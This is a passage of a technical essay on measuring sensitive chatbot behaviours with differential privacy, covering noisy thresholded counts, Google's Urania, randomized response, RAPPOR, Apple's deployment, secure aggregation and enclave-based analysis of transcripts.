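Adding noise to counts may not protect users if the categories come from the chats. Suppose a language model writes a label for each user's main concern, and one user gets the label "believes a dead brother speaks through the chatbot". The label would appear only if that person were in the data, so publishing it reveals their presence even if the count is noisy.

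Researchers met this problem when they tried to publish lists of search queries. The usual solution is to add Laplace noise to each count, then publish only the categories whose noisy count exceeds a threshold. *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (Harrison and Manurangsi, 2026) traces this method to the work on search queries. A category with one user can still be published if the noise is large enough, and δ has to account for that probability. In Ted's example about favourite colours, with ε of about 1.1 and a threshold of five, a colour that only one person chose would still appear 0.6% of the time.

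If each user belongs to one category, the threshold τ has to satisfy

½ × e^(−ε(τ − 1)) = δ, which gives τ = 1 + ln(1 ÷ 2δ) ÷ ε.

With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the threshold is about 14 users. A category with 10 users would appear less than 1% of the time, one with 14 users about 44% of the time, and one with 20 users almost always. The 7 or 8 cases in a group of 5,000 would almost certainly be left out if the provider had not listed their category in advance.

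Even the best method could do only slightly better. A category with no users must never appear, so the definition allows a category with one user to appear with a probability of at most δ. Each additional user can multiply this limit by e^ε and add δ. For ten users, the highest possible probability is δ × (1 + e + e² + … + e⁹), or about 1.3%. Harrison and Manurangsi developed the best possible method for a related definition when each user belongs to one category. They also showed that a method that publishes only category names can include slightly more of them than one that also publishes counts. They proved that when users can belong to several categories, sometimes no single method is best for every data set.

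Some organisations also require every published group to contain a minimum number of real people. Checking only the noisy count can't ensure this, because the noise may lift a smaller group over the threshold. Matsumoto and colleagues therefore check both the exact count and the noisy one. This could also fix the weakness in the 100-user minimum that the attacker with 99 accounts exploited. With Laplace noise, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the provider would publish a category only if it had at least 100 real users and a noisy count above about 113. If the target were the hundredth user, the category would appear only about once in a million attempts.

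### Urania: themes with a mathematical guarantee

Noisy counts in fixed categories can measure only behaviours that are already known. In *URANIA* (2025), Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google tried to combine the differential privacy guarantee with theme clustering, which can find new ones. Their system resembles Clio but limits what each conversation can contribute at every step that affects the published text.

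First, a language model summarises each conversation in a sentence of up to 20 words, and an embedding model turns the sentence into a vector. Nobody outside the system sees these summaries or vectors, so this step needs no noise.

The system then groups the vectors with a differentially private version of k-means. In ordinary k-means, one unusual conversation can pull a group's centre towards itself. The private version adds noise to limit this effect and releases only the centres. The system assigns each conversation to its nearest centre but does not publish the assignments.

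Next, Urania adds noise to the size of each group and drops any group whose noisy size is below a threshold. Noise can occasionally lift an empty group above the threshold. Urania then gives that group random keywords, because leaving it blank would reveal that it was empty. With a low threshold, readers could therefore see a theme that describes no conversations.

For each remaining group, a language model reads summaries of a sample of conversations and picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most common. The cap of five works like the cap on messages, so the noise in each keyword count is five times as large as it would be with a cap of one.

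Finally, another language model writes a title and a two-sentence description from the keywords alone, without access to the conversations or their summaries. This step can't weaken the privacy guarantee, because any further processing of a differentially private result is also differentially private.

Urania's total ε is the sum of three parts:

ε = ε for the centres + ε for the group sizes + ε for the keywords.

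Its δ comes from the private clustering. Adding groups doesn't increase the total, since each conversation belongs to only one group. If the keyword list also comes from private chats, producing it uses more ε, and the list can include only keywords that many conversations share. With five keywords per conversation, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Liu and colleagues' formula sets the threshold at 66 conversations.

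### What Urania loses

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compared it with a simplified copy of Clio that they built. The ε totals below include 1 for the group sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Topic coverage compared with simplified Clio |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | no limit | 0.907 |
| Very low | 17 | 0.723 |
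| Low | 14 | 0.461 |
| Medium | 8 | 0.271 |
| High | 5 | 0.078 |

Even the setting that Liu and colleagues call "high privacy" would let an attacker's odds change by a factor of up to 148, and it lost more than 90% of the topics. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the lowest privacy setting to about 300 at the highest. Between the two weakest settings, the number fell by only 11%, but topic coverage fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that private clustering systematically excludes certain types of conversation, though their tests couldn't show which. Rare types seem most likely to be excluded, because a few conversations have little influence on a noisy cluster centre.

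In another test, a language model compared pairs of summaries with the original conversations and preferred Urania's between 62% and 70% of the time. Knop and Liu (2025), in Google's announcement of the system, *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, suggest that common keywords make the summaries more concise and focused. But the preference was still 64% at the "high privacy" setting, where nearly all the topics had disappeared, so this test is a poor measure of what is missing. When the model scored summaries separately from 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4.

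Urania can lose much of the detail in a conversation. For example, when a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues explain that a word such as "Russian" may not have been on the keyword list.

The same could happen to a sensitive behaviour. If no keyword describes people who believe that a chatbot is conscious, Urania can't report them, however many there are. A provider could add "suicide", "delusion" and "dependence" to the list by hand without using up any ε, because the additions would not depend on users' chats. This wouldn't help with a behaviour nobody had thought of, and even a listed keyword would not appear if it were uncommon in every group.

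Urania also protects individual conversations rather than whole users, which Liu and colleagues leave to future work. If Marta's 300 nightly conversations formed their own group, its noisy size could easily exceed the threshold, and the published keywords would describe her alone. Clio requires a minimum number of accounts in each group, which would stop this particular leak.

### A weak test of privacy

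Liu and colleagues tested the protection on sets of 100 synthetic conversations. Half the sets included one sensitive conversation about health. They ran each system 200 times and tried to detect the sensitive conversation by measuring how closely any published summary resembled it. They reported the AUC, the probability that a set with the sensitive conversation scores higher than a set without it. The attack's AUC was 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

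Knop and Liu call this evidence of "significantly stronger protection", but the experiment is too small to support that. With 100 runs of each kind, the standard error of an AUC is about 0.04, so the difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. The attack also barely worked against the system without noise. Annamalai and colleagues' planted chats would be a much harder test.

The test used ε = 21, at which the mathematical guarantee gives almost no protection. Urania may be much safer in practice, since the guarantee covers the worst possible case, but a provider that relied on this would again be depending on experiments rather than a proof. Knop and Liu also write that the design makes it impossible for planted instructions to make the model reveal sensitive data. The final model can't quote a chat it never sees, but it could still mention a disease if that disease were on the keyword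 list and one person's conversation helped select it. The guarantee makes this less likely when ε is small but doesn't rule it out.

In June 2026, Google was still working out how to use the system. That month, *A DP Framework for Gaining Insights into AI Chatbot Use* (Pravilov, 2026) discussed the system's limitations and the operational challenges of applying it to real services.

### Errors and risks that noise leaves in place

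Differential privacy adds noise to the provider's count but does not correct errors already in it. If a classifier flags 2,349 users when only 1,500 show the behaviour, adding noise with ε = 1 would typically give a count between 2,346 and 2,352. The provider can apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to the noisy count without using any more ε. However, if it measured the classifier's error rates on private chats, those rates also reveal a little about the people who wrote the chats, so a full privacy guarantee has to cover the rates too.

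Software can weaken the guarantee too. The proofs assume infinitely precise numbers, but computers round them, and an attacker can sometimes use the pattern of rounding to work out the true count. Matsumoto and colleagues use a specialised library to generate noise safely, though they warn that their software doesn't prevent other leaks, such as from how long a query takes. Readers also can't tell from a published figure whether the provider drew the noise at random.

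The guarantee covers only what the provider publishes. The provider still holds the chats, the classifier's labels and the exact counts, however small ε is. Hiding an answer from the provider as well requires adding the noise before the answer leaves the user's device.

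## Adding noise to each person's answer: randomized response

Randomized response changes answers at random before anyone collects them, so users don't have to trust the provider to add the noise. This makes the estimate less accurate, because the total contains noise from every user. At ε = 1, a sample of a million users is too small to reliably distinguish a prevalence of 0.15% from zero, but 800 million users are more than enough.

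### Warner's method

Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965) describes a way to survey people about things they would rather not admit to an interviewer. In one version, each person uses a spinner that the interviewer can't see. The person answers truthfully if it lands on "true", which happens with probability p, and falsely if it lands on "false". If Marta says that she depends on a chatbot, her answer may be false because the spinner landed on "false".

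The interviewer can still estimate the share of people who depend on a chatbot. Write π for the true share and λ for the share who say yes. The yes answers come from people with the behaviour who tell the truth and people without it who lie:

λ = p × π + (1 − p) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (λ + p − 1) ÷ (2p − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction for a classifier whose sensitivity and specificity both equal p. A provider has to measure a real classifier's specificity, but here the survey designer chooses it. The formula fails at p = 0.5, where the answers contain no information.

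With n independent answers, λ has a variance of λ(1 − λ) ÷ n. The estimate divides λ by 2p − 1, so its variance is larger by a factor of 1 ÷ (2p − 1)². Substituting the first formula for λ splits the result into two parts:

variance = π(1 − π) ÷ n + p(1 − p) ÷ (n(2p − 1)²).

The first part is ordinary sampling error, and the second comes from the spinner. In Warner's example, half the population belongs to the sensitive group and p is 0.75. The survey then needs about 400 people for a standard error of five percentage points, compared with 100 if everyone answered a direct question honestly.

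The method also satisfies differential privacy. Someone with the behaviour says yes with probability p, and someone without it says yes with probability 1 − p. For an answer of no, the probabilities are reversed. Either answer can therefore change an observer's odds by a factor of at most p ÷ (1 − p). Setting this equal to e^ε gives

p = e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε).

Computer scientists call this local differential privacy. The guarantee applies to each answer, so it protects Marta from whoever collects the answers as well as from readers of the published total.

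### A rare behaviour at ε = 1

At ε = 1, p is about 0.73. Suppose a million users answer and 1,500 of them show the behaviour. About 270,000 will say yes, but only about 1,100 of those will actually show it. A yes therefore raises the probability that a user shows the behaviour from 0.15% to 0.41%.

The small difference that protects users also makes the cases hard to count. Compared with a population that has no cases, the 1,500 cases add about 693 to the expected number of yes answers, but that number has a standard deviation of about 444. Dividing 444 by 2p − 1 gives a standard error of 960 users, or 0.096 percentage points. The estimate would be below zero about 6% of the time.

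The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of users, so it takes about 41 million users to bring it down to a tenth of the true share. With 800 million users, the standard error is about 0.003 percentage points, so 95% of estimates would fall between 0.143% and 0.157%.

A higher ε helps a lot, but it makes each answer more revealing:

| ε | Chance of a true answer | Standard error with 1 million users | Users needed for a 10% relative error | Chance that a "yes" is a real case |
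|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.198 points | 174 million | 0.25% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.096 points | 41 million | 0.41% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.043 points | 8.1 million | 1.1% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.014 points | 0.9 million | 7.6% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.004 points | 81,000 | 82% |

The last column is for an observer who knows nothing about the user beyond the national share. At ε = 4, this observer would still think a yes was probably false. Marta's former husband, who already thinks there is a 50% chance that her true answer is yes, would become 98% sure of it.

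Noise added centrally at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 1.4 users, whatever the size of the group. With randomized response, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the group's size, so it is 960 users for a million people and 27,000 for 800 million. An error of 27,000 is tolerable when the true count is 1.2 million. In a region with 5,000 users, however, the standard deviation would be about 68 users, far more than the seven or eight cases expected there.

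### Where the random step could go in a chatbot

The random step could run on the user's phone. At the end of each week, a small classifier there could read Marta's conversations and produce a single yes-or-no label. The phone would flip the label with 27% probability and send only the resulting label.

With an ordinary chatbot, this hides nothing from the provider, which already has the text and could run its own classifier.

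The provider could instead label chats on its own servers, flip each label at random and store only the result. This would help if the labels leaked separately from the chats, or if a court demanded them after the provider had deleted the chats. Users would have to trust the provider to discard the original labels. But a provider they can trust to do that could keep only a running total of the labels and add a little noise to it. This would be far more accurate and leave no individual labels to leak. Storing noisy labels makes sense mainly if the provider wants to analyse them later in ways it hasn't yet planned.

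Randomized response is much more useful when the provider never receives the text, as with a chatbot that runs entirely on the phone. But the classifier then has to run on the phone too. In *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025), Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues point out that smaller on-device models limit the quality of the labels and that running them can slow the device. The provider also can't check the labels against the conversations, so it would have to measure the classifier's error rates on other people's chats.

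Fake devices can also distort the estimate. At ε = 1, a device that always sends yes adds about 1.6 users to the estimate, because the correction scales up every answer. A thousand such devices would roughly double a true count of 1,500. At ε = 0.1, each would add more than ten users.

### RAPPOR and repeated answers

If Marta's phone drew fresh noise every week, the provider could average her answers. Over a year at ε = 1, someone who depended on a chatbot every week would send about 38 yeses and someone who never did would send about 14, so the provider could almost always tell them apart.

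*RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes the solution Google used in its Chrome browser. One aim was to find out which websites malicious software was setting as people's homepages. The browser converted the homepage's address into a pattern of 128 bits, randomized each bit once, and stored the noisy pattern to reuse in every report on that homepage. It also added fresh noise to each report, which made it harder to recognise a browser by its pattern.

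For the homepage data, a single report had an ε of 0.53. Even someone who collected unlimited reports could learn only the stored noisy pattern, for which the paper's formula gives an ε of about 2.04.

This works if the true answer stays the same. Signs of suicidal planning may appear one week and disappear the next, so the phone would need a stored answer for each state. If the two stored answers differed, a provider that collected enough reports could see when Marta's state changed, though not necessarily in which direction. Erlingsson and colleagues warn that the protection weakens when a person's successive answers are related.

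About 14 million Chrome users who had opted in sent data each day. The analysis found 31 unexpected homepage domains. Erlingsson and colleagues wrote that, optimistically, the system could find any domain used by more than 0.1% of respondents, or about 14,000 people. This looks too optimistic, because the variance formula that reproduces the errors in their simulation gives a standard error of about 21,000 people for these settings. A domain would probably need several times 14,000 users to be detected.

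Their general figures for rare items are less encouraging. At an ε of about 1.1, it takes a million reports to find an item with a frequency of 1%, 100 million for 0.1% and 10 billion for 0.01%. These numbers are for searches through many possible items, where chance produces more false discoveries. A provider with one fixed question about suicide would need fewer reports, but would still need about 100 times as many for a behaviour ten times rarer.

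### Apple's system and its critics

Apple announced in 2016 that it would use local differential privacy to learn things such as which emoji people choose and which new words they type. The system flips each bit of an encoded answer with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^ε), which is Warner's 1 − p. Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* reports that the system reached hundreds of millions of users.

Apple did not at first publish its ε values, so Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked them out from the software. Each item had an ε of 1 or 2, but a device could send several items a day. The settings for the four uses Apple first announced allowed a total ε of 16 per day, and any unused part carried over. One of these uses didn't yet seem to work on Macs, so the actual maximum there was 6 per day.

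Tang and colleagues objected most strongly to the secrecy. Apple could raise the limits without anyone noticing, and they found that the daily total had risen by at least 29 in a test version of the next iPhone software.

Apple's technical overview, *Differential Privacy*, later gave values of 2 or 4 per contribution, with one or two contributions a day for each feature that had listed limits. For health data, the phone reported which types of data a person edited, such as sleep or heart rate, but not the data themselves. Ted's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* converts Apple's published values into daily totals, from 2 for health data types to 16 for new words.

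Apple argues that nobody can link one person's answers together, because the contributions carry no identifier and it doesn't store IP addresses. If that is true, the daily and yearly totals greatly overstate the risk. But users then have to trust Apple not to link the answers, and local differential privacy was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

Like Apple, other companies often disclose too little about their settings, according to *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025). It also found that companies and governments use a wider range of ε values than academic researchers do. OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* describes a public registry, opened in 2025, whose entries include the ε values and whether the noise is local or central.

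### What runs now

RAPPOR is now deprecated, according to Ted. Chrome's developers had begun replacing parts of it by 2018. *Remove RAPPOR stat collecting code* (Kochi, 2018) switched the statistics for two web features to another Chrome reporting system.

Apple still uses randomized response. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* describes how Apple learns what people ask for when they create custom emoji. Apple asks randomly chosen devices, from users who have opted in, whether they have seen a particular fragment of a request. A device may answer truthfully or send a random response. Apple sets the noise so that hundreds of people must use the same term before it becomes visible. The post doesn't give ε.

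For longer texts such as emails, Apple writes synthetic messages and sends numerical representations of them to a small number of devices. Each device compares them with a few of its user's recent emails and sends back a noisy report of which is closest. A provider could use the same approach to learn which synthetic conversations most resemble real ones on people's phones. But each device has to choose the closest example even if none is a good match, so how often an example is chosen wouldn't show how common a behaviour is. The noise would also hide very rare conversations.

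Microsoft's system for measuring how long people use Windows apps also adds noise locally. Ted lists its ε as 1.672 for each six-hour period, which adds up to about 6.7 a day. None of these systems measures sensitive conversations with a chatbot.

### Getting by with less noise

Randomized response needs so much noise because the collector sees each answer separately. If the collector saw only the combined answers, much less noise would be enough.

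One way to reduce the noise is to send the answers through a shuffler, a separate service that removes identifiers and mixes up the order. The provider then learns only how many people said yes. Suppose each of a million phones has a one in 5,000 chance of replacing its answer with a coin toss. About 200 phones will send a random answer, and the yeses among those are enough to hide whether Marta's answer was yes or no. Even if the provider knew everybody else's true answer, the guarantee would be at least as strong as ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The noise in the total would be about 10 users instead of 960.

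Without the shuffler, Marta's answer would have an ε of about 9.2, which is very little protection. She therefore has to trust the shuffler not to tell the provider who sent what, and enough other phones have to add their noise. Ted lists a comparable drop in a system Google uses to find new words for its phone keyboard, from an ε of 10 on each device to 0.32 for the combined result. The 0.32 applies to a single word, and each user can contribute up to 60 words in 60 days.

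A system called Prio splits each answer between two or more servers. For example, if Marta's answer is yes, which counts as 1, her phone could choose a random number from 0 to 99, such as 83, and send it to one server. It would send 18 to the other, because 83 + 18 = 101, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 100. Each number is random on its own, so neither server learns her answer.

If Ben and Carla both answer no, Ben's phone might send 40 to the first server and 60 to the second, and Carla's might send 12 and 88. The first server's total is 135 and the second's is 166. These add up to 301, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 100, and that remainder is the number of yeses. A real system would use a number much larger than 100, so that the number of yeses would always be smaller than it.

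A dishonest phone could send two numbers that add up to 50 and be counted as 50 people. Prio prevents this by requiring each phone to prove mathematically that its hidden answer is 0 or 1, but the phone can still lie about which it is. The two servers also have to belong to organisations that won't share their data with each other, because together they could recover every answer.

*Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (Talwar, Jina and colleagues, 2023) builds on Prio. Its design adds up answers from a random sample of devices and hides which devices are in the sample. The researchers, mostly at Apple, calculate that this sampling can lower ε from about 100 to about 1 for typical settings in training a model across many phones.

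The design could be particularly useful for measuring rare behaviours, which is more efficient if phones with something to report are more likely to send a message than other phones. Normally, sending a message would then suggest that the user had something to report. Talwar and colleagues avoid this by keeping the senders anonymous.

Secure aggregation can work without a second organisation. In a simple version, each pair of phones agrees on a random number. One phone adds the number to its answer and the other subtracts it from its own. The random numbers cancel out in the total, and the server can't read any individual answer. Google has used more elaborate versions, but the phones had to stay online for several rounds of messages.

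*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, May 2026) announced a Google design that needs only one message from each phone. The server combines the encrypted answers without decrypting them. Small committees of phones hold the information needed to decrypt the total, which already includes noise when it is revealed. All this runs inside a secure enclave, but the encryption should still protect the answers if someone breaks into the hardware.

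Google plans to use the design for SafetyCore, an Android service that helps detect unwanted content on people's phones. Google wants to measure how well the classifiers work without seeing what they flagged. A provider would need something similar for a chatbot that runs on the phone. However, Gascón and Raykova don't explain how the phone would know whether an alert was correct.

Secure totals still need noise, because otherwise a provider could use fake phones to work out Marta's answer, much like the attacker with 99 accounts. Cheu and colleagues cite this weakness as one reason some systems have each phone add a small amount of noise.

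The table compares the noise for a count of a million users at ε = 1:

| Method | Standard deviation of the noise | What Marta has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added by the provider | 1.4 users | The provider |
| Randomized response | 960 users | The software on her own phone |
| Shuffled answers, with δ = 10⁻⁶ | about 10 users | The shuffler, and enough other phones to add noise |
| Two servers that each add noise to their total | 2 users | At least one of the two servers |

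The last row assumes that either server's noise would be enough by itself, so Marta is still protected if the other cheats.

### Asking users instead

Outside researchers can also use randomized response as Warner intended, by asking people about their chatbot use in a survey. They don't need the provider's help or access to anyone's chats.

Warner hoped that people would be more honest if their answers revealed less. Whether the added honesty is worth the extra noise depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose 20% of students have used a chatbot to cheat, and half of them would deny it if asked directly. A direct survey would then find about 10%. If everyone followed the instructions for randomized response, with p = 0.75, it would be more accurate than direct questioning in any survey with more than about 80 people.

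If the true share is 0.15% and half of those people deny it, a direct survey would give an estimate of about 0.075%. That error is half the true share but only 0.075 percentage points, so randomized response would be more accurate only with more than about 1.3 million respondents.

A list experiment is another way to hide individual answers. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups and ask how many statements on a list apply to them, without asking which ones. Both groups see the same harmless statements, but one group's list also includes a sensitive one. The difference between the groups' average answers is an estimate of the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies. *Unveiling the Use of AI Tools for Written Assignments among Students* (Bazer, 2025) describes a planned list experiment with 600 students in the Philippines, using four harmless statements and one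 about AI.

If each harmless statement applied independently to half the students, the standard error would be about eight percentage points. That may be precise enough to measure something that a third of students do. Measuring a share of 0.15% with a relative error of 10% would require about 180 million people using the same list.

Researchers have used list experiments to study cheating with AI. *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) surveyed undergraduates in Vietnam. When asked directly, 9.6% admitted cheating with ChatGPT, but the list experiment gave an estimate of 23.7%. Newton, of Swansea University, used a modified list experiment with students in the UK and estimated that 22% had cheated in the 2023/24 academic year, though it wasn't always clear that what the students described was cheating.

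### When people don't follow the instructions

Indirect questions can count innocent people as guilty, so the higher estimate is not always closer to the truth, even though people have reasons to hide cheating and few reasons to invent it. *False Positives and the „More-is-Better“ Assumption in Sensitive Question Research* (Wolter and Diekmann, 2020) explains this problem.

Many of the tests concern the crosswise model, a version of Warner's method without a spinner. It pairs a sensitive statement with a harmless one whose probability is known, such as "my mother was born in January". People say whether their answers to the two statements are the same or different. The mathematics is the same as Warner's, with the probability of the harmless statement in place of p.

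Wolter and Diekmann collect results for questions whose true answer is no for almost everyone. In a 2017 study by Höglinger and Diekmann, the crosswise model estimated that 8% of people had received an organ transplant and that 5% had had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. A list experiment by Riambau and Ostwald estimated that 12% of respondents had been invited to dinner with the prime minister of Singapore.

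*More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) tested several versions of randomized response at the individual level, which lets researchers separate false admissions from false denials. Wolter and Diekmann report a false positive rate of 10% for the crosswise model. Other versions can err in the opposite direction. Across six studies where the true share was known, randomized response gave more accurate estimates than direct questions, but they were still clearly too low.

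False positives of this size might explain much of the 14-point gap that Nguyen and Goto found. But their two methods gave similar results when they asked whether students intended to cheat, which suggests that the list didn't raise the estimate for every question.

For rare behaviours, even a little non-compliance can make the estimate several times too high. People who ignore the instructions and answer at random say yes half the time, so the formula gives the same result for them as for a group in which 50% have the behaviour. If 1% of respondents do this, they add about half a percentage point, turning a true share of 0.15% into an estimate of about 0.65%. An estimate of 8% for organ transplants would result if about 16% of people answered at random.

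People who always say no to protect themselves cause the opposite error. At p = 0.75, at least a quarter of answers should be yes, so each 1% of people who always say no lowers the estimate by about half a percentage point. If 1% did this, the true share of 0.15% would be estimated at about −0.35%. If both errors occur, they may partly cancel, and a plausible result could be correct only by accident.

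Researchers can include a question whose true answer is almost always no and subtract its estimate from the estimate for the sensitive question. This assumes that people make the same mistakes on both questions, but someone might answer carelessly about Chagas disease and cautiously about suicide. A survey app could also add the noise itself so that people wouldn't have to follow complicated instructions, but anyone who didn't trust the app to do this might still lie.

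## Analysing chats inside secure enclaves

With randomized response and secure totals, a classifier has to run on the user's phone, where only a small model fits. A secure enclave lets the phone send the full text to a server instead. A program there labels the text and adds noise, and the server's operator shouldn't be able to read any of it. Google runs such a system, and outsiders can check much of how it handles people's data, but not what the published counts measure.

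### How an enclave keeps its operator out

Companies have long encrypted data on disks and in transit across networks. Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that this protection disappears while a model processes a prompt. The text then sits in memory in readable form, and whoever controls the machine can copy it.

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, keeps the memory encrypted too. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the version that the chip maker AMD builds into its server processors. A small separate processor on the chip creates a new encryption key for each enclave and never reveals it to the rest of the machine. The chip decrypts data as it comes in from memory and encrypts it again as it goes back. Someone with full control of the server can still shut the enclave down, but should see only scrambled data.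 The hardware detects attempts to alter that data.

None of this would help if a phone couldn't tell an enclave from an ordinary server pretending to be one. Remote attestation solves this problem with a fingerprint of the software. As the enclave starts, the chip goes through the memory one page at a time and calculates

new fingerprint = hash(previous fingerprint, page contents, page address, page type, permissions).

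A hash function turns any data into a short string, and in practice nobody can find two inputs with the same result. The program's fingerprint is a hash, so changing one byte of the program changes the fingerprint. The chip puts the fingerprint in a report and signs it with a key that depends on fuses set in the factory. Anyone can check the signature against AMD's certificates. The program can also add 64 bytes to the report, such as the hash of an encryption key. A phone can then use the report to identify which program will be able to decrypt a message encrypted with that key.

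The fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show what it does. Asad and colleagues point out that if somebody launches software with a backdoor, the chip will still sign a valid report for it. The fingerprint also leaves out anything the program loads after it starts, such as files from a disk or instructions an analyst types in.

### One transcript in Google's system

Google first used enclaves for this kind of analysis to find new words for its phone keyboard, as Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes. In October 2025 it announced a version that includes a language model. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google applied this version to Recorder, an app that records and transcribes speech on Pixel phones. Suppose Marta has turned on the setting "Improve for everyone" and dictates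 a note about how badly she has slept since her divorce.

Her phone first fetches a public key, which can encrypt the transcript but not decrypt it. A key management service running in an enclave holds the matching private key. The phone checks the evidence that this service is genuine, encrypts the transcript and attaches an access policy. The policy lists the programs that may process the transcript, the ε and δ they must use, and how many results may include it. The phone then uploads the encrypted transcript and policy, and can disconnect.

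When Google starts an analysis, it sends the encrypted transcripts to programs in other enclaves. Each program must request a key from the key service, which compares the program's attestation report with the policy. If Google had changed the program to save a copy of Marta's note, the program's fingerprint would be different and the service would not release the key.

The program decrypts Marta's note and uses Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with about four billion parameters, to answer a fixed question about it, such as what kind of recording it is. The answer might be "note to self". The program then resets the model before the next transcript, so her words can't affect anyone else's label. Several such programs each count the labels for their share of the transcripts and send encrypted subtotals to a final program, which adds them up and applies the noise.

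Google can't read even this noisy total until the key service has recorded that the transcripts contributed to it. In Cheu and colleagues' example policy, each upload can contribute only once. Google can't erase the record and start again, because the service keeps it in the same protected memory as the decryption keys, and restarting the service would destroy both. The keys also have expiry dates, but the service has to rely on a clock that Google controls, so outsiders can't verify that it deletes them on time.

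### The public log and reproducible builds

Marta's phone needs a way to check which fingerprints to accept. If Google could send each phone a private list, it could include in hers the fingerprint of a program that leaks her notes. Phones therefore accept a key service or an access policy only if it appears in a transparency log, a public record whose past entries nobody can change unnoticed. Google could still approve a program that leaks notes, but the approval would be public.

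The log entries are hashes, so readers can't learn anything about the software from them alone. Google therefore publishes the source code and makes its builds reproducible, so anyone who compiles the code gets the same program, byte for byte. An outside verifier can read the code, compile it and compare the program's hash with the one in the log, without Google's cooperation.

Somebody has to read the program's code, though. A phone checks only that an entry exists, so a bad program could process transcripts for weeks before anyone inspects it. Marta also has to trust the Recorder app, which has her transcript before the phone encrypts it.

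### What Google measured with it

The one result Lagzdin and Ramage published from Recorder is a chart of the relative frequency of topics at ε = 1. They did not report how often Gemma labelled transcripts correctly.

The system could count fairly rare behaviours if the labels were correct. In a June 2026 talk, *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, Tandon said that Google processes up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch. A behaviour that occurs in 0.15% of inputs would appear about 150 times in a batch of that size. With one label per transcript and ε = 1, the noise added for privacy would have a standard deviation of about 1.4, compared with 12 from sampling.

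However, an analyst would need to list the behaviour in advance, because the system suppresses the rarest labels it discovers on its own. Tandon's slides give "alien encounter" as an example of a label it would suppress.

As with any classifier of rare behaviours, false alarms would matter much more than the noise. Clinicians can't read the transcripts to measure Gemma's false alarm rate, so Google would have to estimate it from other people's recordings. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest running a second model inside the enclave to rate the quality of Recorder's summaries. Such a model could also check the labels, though it might make the same mistakes as Gemma.

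The system can also choose the cap on each person's contribution automatically, but this could go badly wrong for a rare behaviour. Cheu and colleagues set aside a random part of the data, make a noisy estimate of the 83rd percentile of people's contributions and use that as the cap. Far more than 83% of people would have sent no messages about suicide, for example, so if the calculation included them, the cap would be close to zero and the estimated total number of such messages would be far too low. Giving each person a single yes-or-no label avoids the problem because the cap is then one.

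### "User-level" protection and single uploads

Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee behind their chart as "user-level", while Cheu and colleagues say that the system protects a single upload. Both descriptions are correct if each phone contributed at most one upload to the chart, because removing that upload would remove everything the chart contains about one person. Cheu and colleagues tell analysts who want to protect each user's data for a week to account for this when planning the upload schedule.

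If Marta's phone sent five uploads for the same chart, her guarantee would weaken from ε = 1 to ε = 5, and further charts would add to that total. An outside verifier can confirm the ε for each upload by reading the access policy, but the total for each user also depends on how often their phone sends data.

Google plans to fix this by putting an identifier inside the encrypted part of each upload. The program in the enclave could then group each user's uploads over a chosen period and limit that user's total contribution. The access policy would state the period, so outsiders could check it too.

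### Why the question stays hidden

Google's analysts give Gemma its prompt and load its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) after the program has started. Neither affects the program's fingerprint, and the access policy doesn't cover them. Cheu and colleagues left them out on purpose, because the noise hides each upload regardless of what the model was asked about it. Tandon's slides summarise the design as taking any prompt and returning a differentially private histogram.

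This is a strength for privacy. Developers can change the question often without publishing a new policy, and even a question written to single out Marta would produce only a noisy total. But the same arrangement is a serious gap for anyone who wants to check a prevalence estimate.

Suppose a provider used such a system on 100,000 users. It might find 50 cases using the question "Does the user describe a specific plan to end their life?" and 400 using "Does the user express any wish to die?" The attestation reports, log entries and ε would be the same for both, so the provider could publish the first number under a heading that fits the second, and nobody outside could tell. It could also load a model trained to return "no" more often. Or it could try ten wordings and publish the lowest result, since the limit of one use per upload would still let it test each wording on different users.

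An honest provider could make the same mistake by publishing a figure from an early draft of the question.

| Part of the estimate | Can an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|
| Which programs could decrypt the uploads | Yes |
| The noise method, ε and δ | Yes, for each upload |
| How many results could include an upload | Yes |
| The question the model answered | No |
| The model's weights | No |
| The cap on each upload's contribution | No |
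| Whether the uploads came from real users | No |
| Whether the provider left any uploads out | No |

Adding the question to the policy looks technically simple. The policy already fixes settings such as ε, so it could also contain a hash of the question and of the model's weights. But phones attach the policy when they upload, so a provider would have to settle the wording before it collected the data, and replacing a poor question would require new uploads. That would inconvenience developers who want to experiment, but it would also stop a provider from choosing the question after seeing the answers.

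### Fake, missing and unrepresentative uploads

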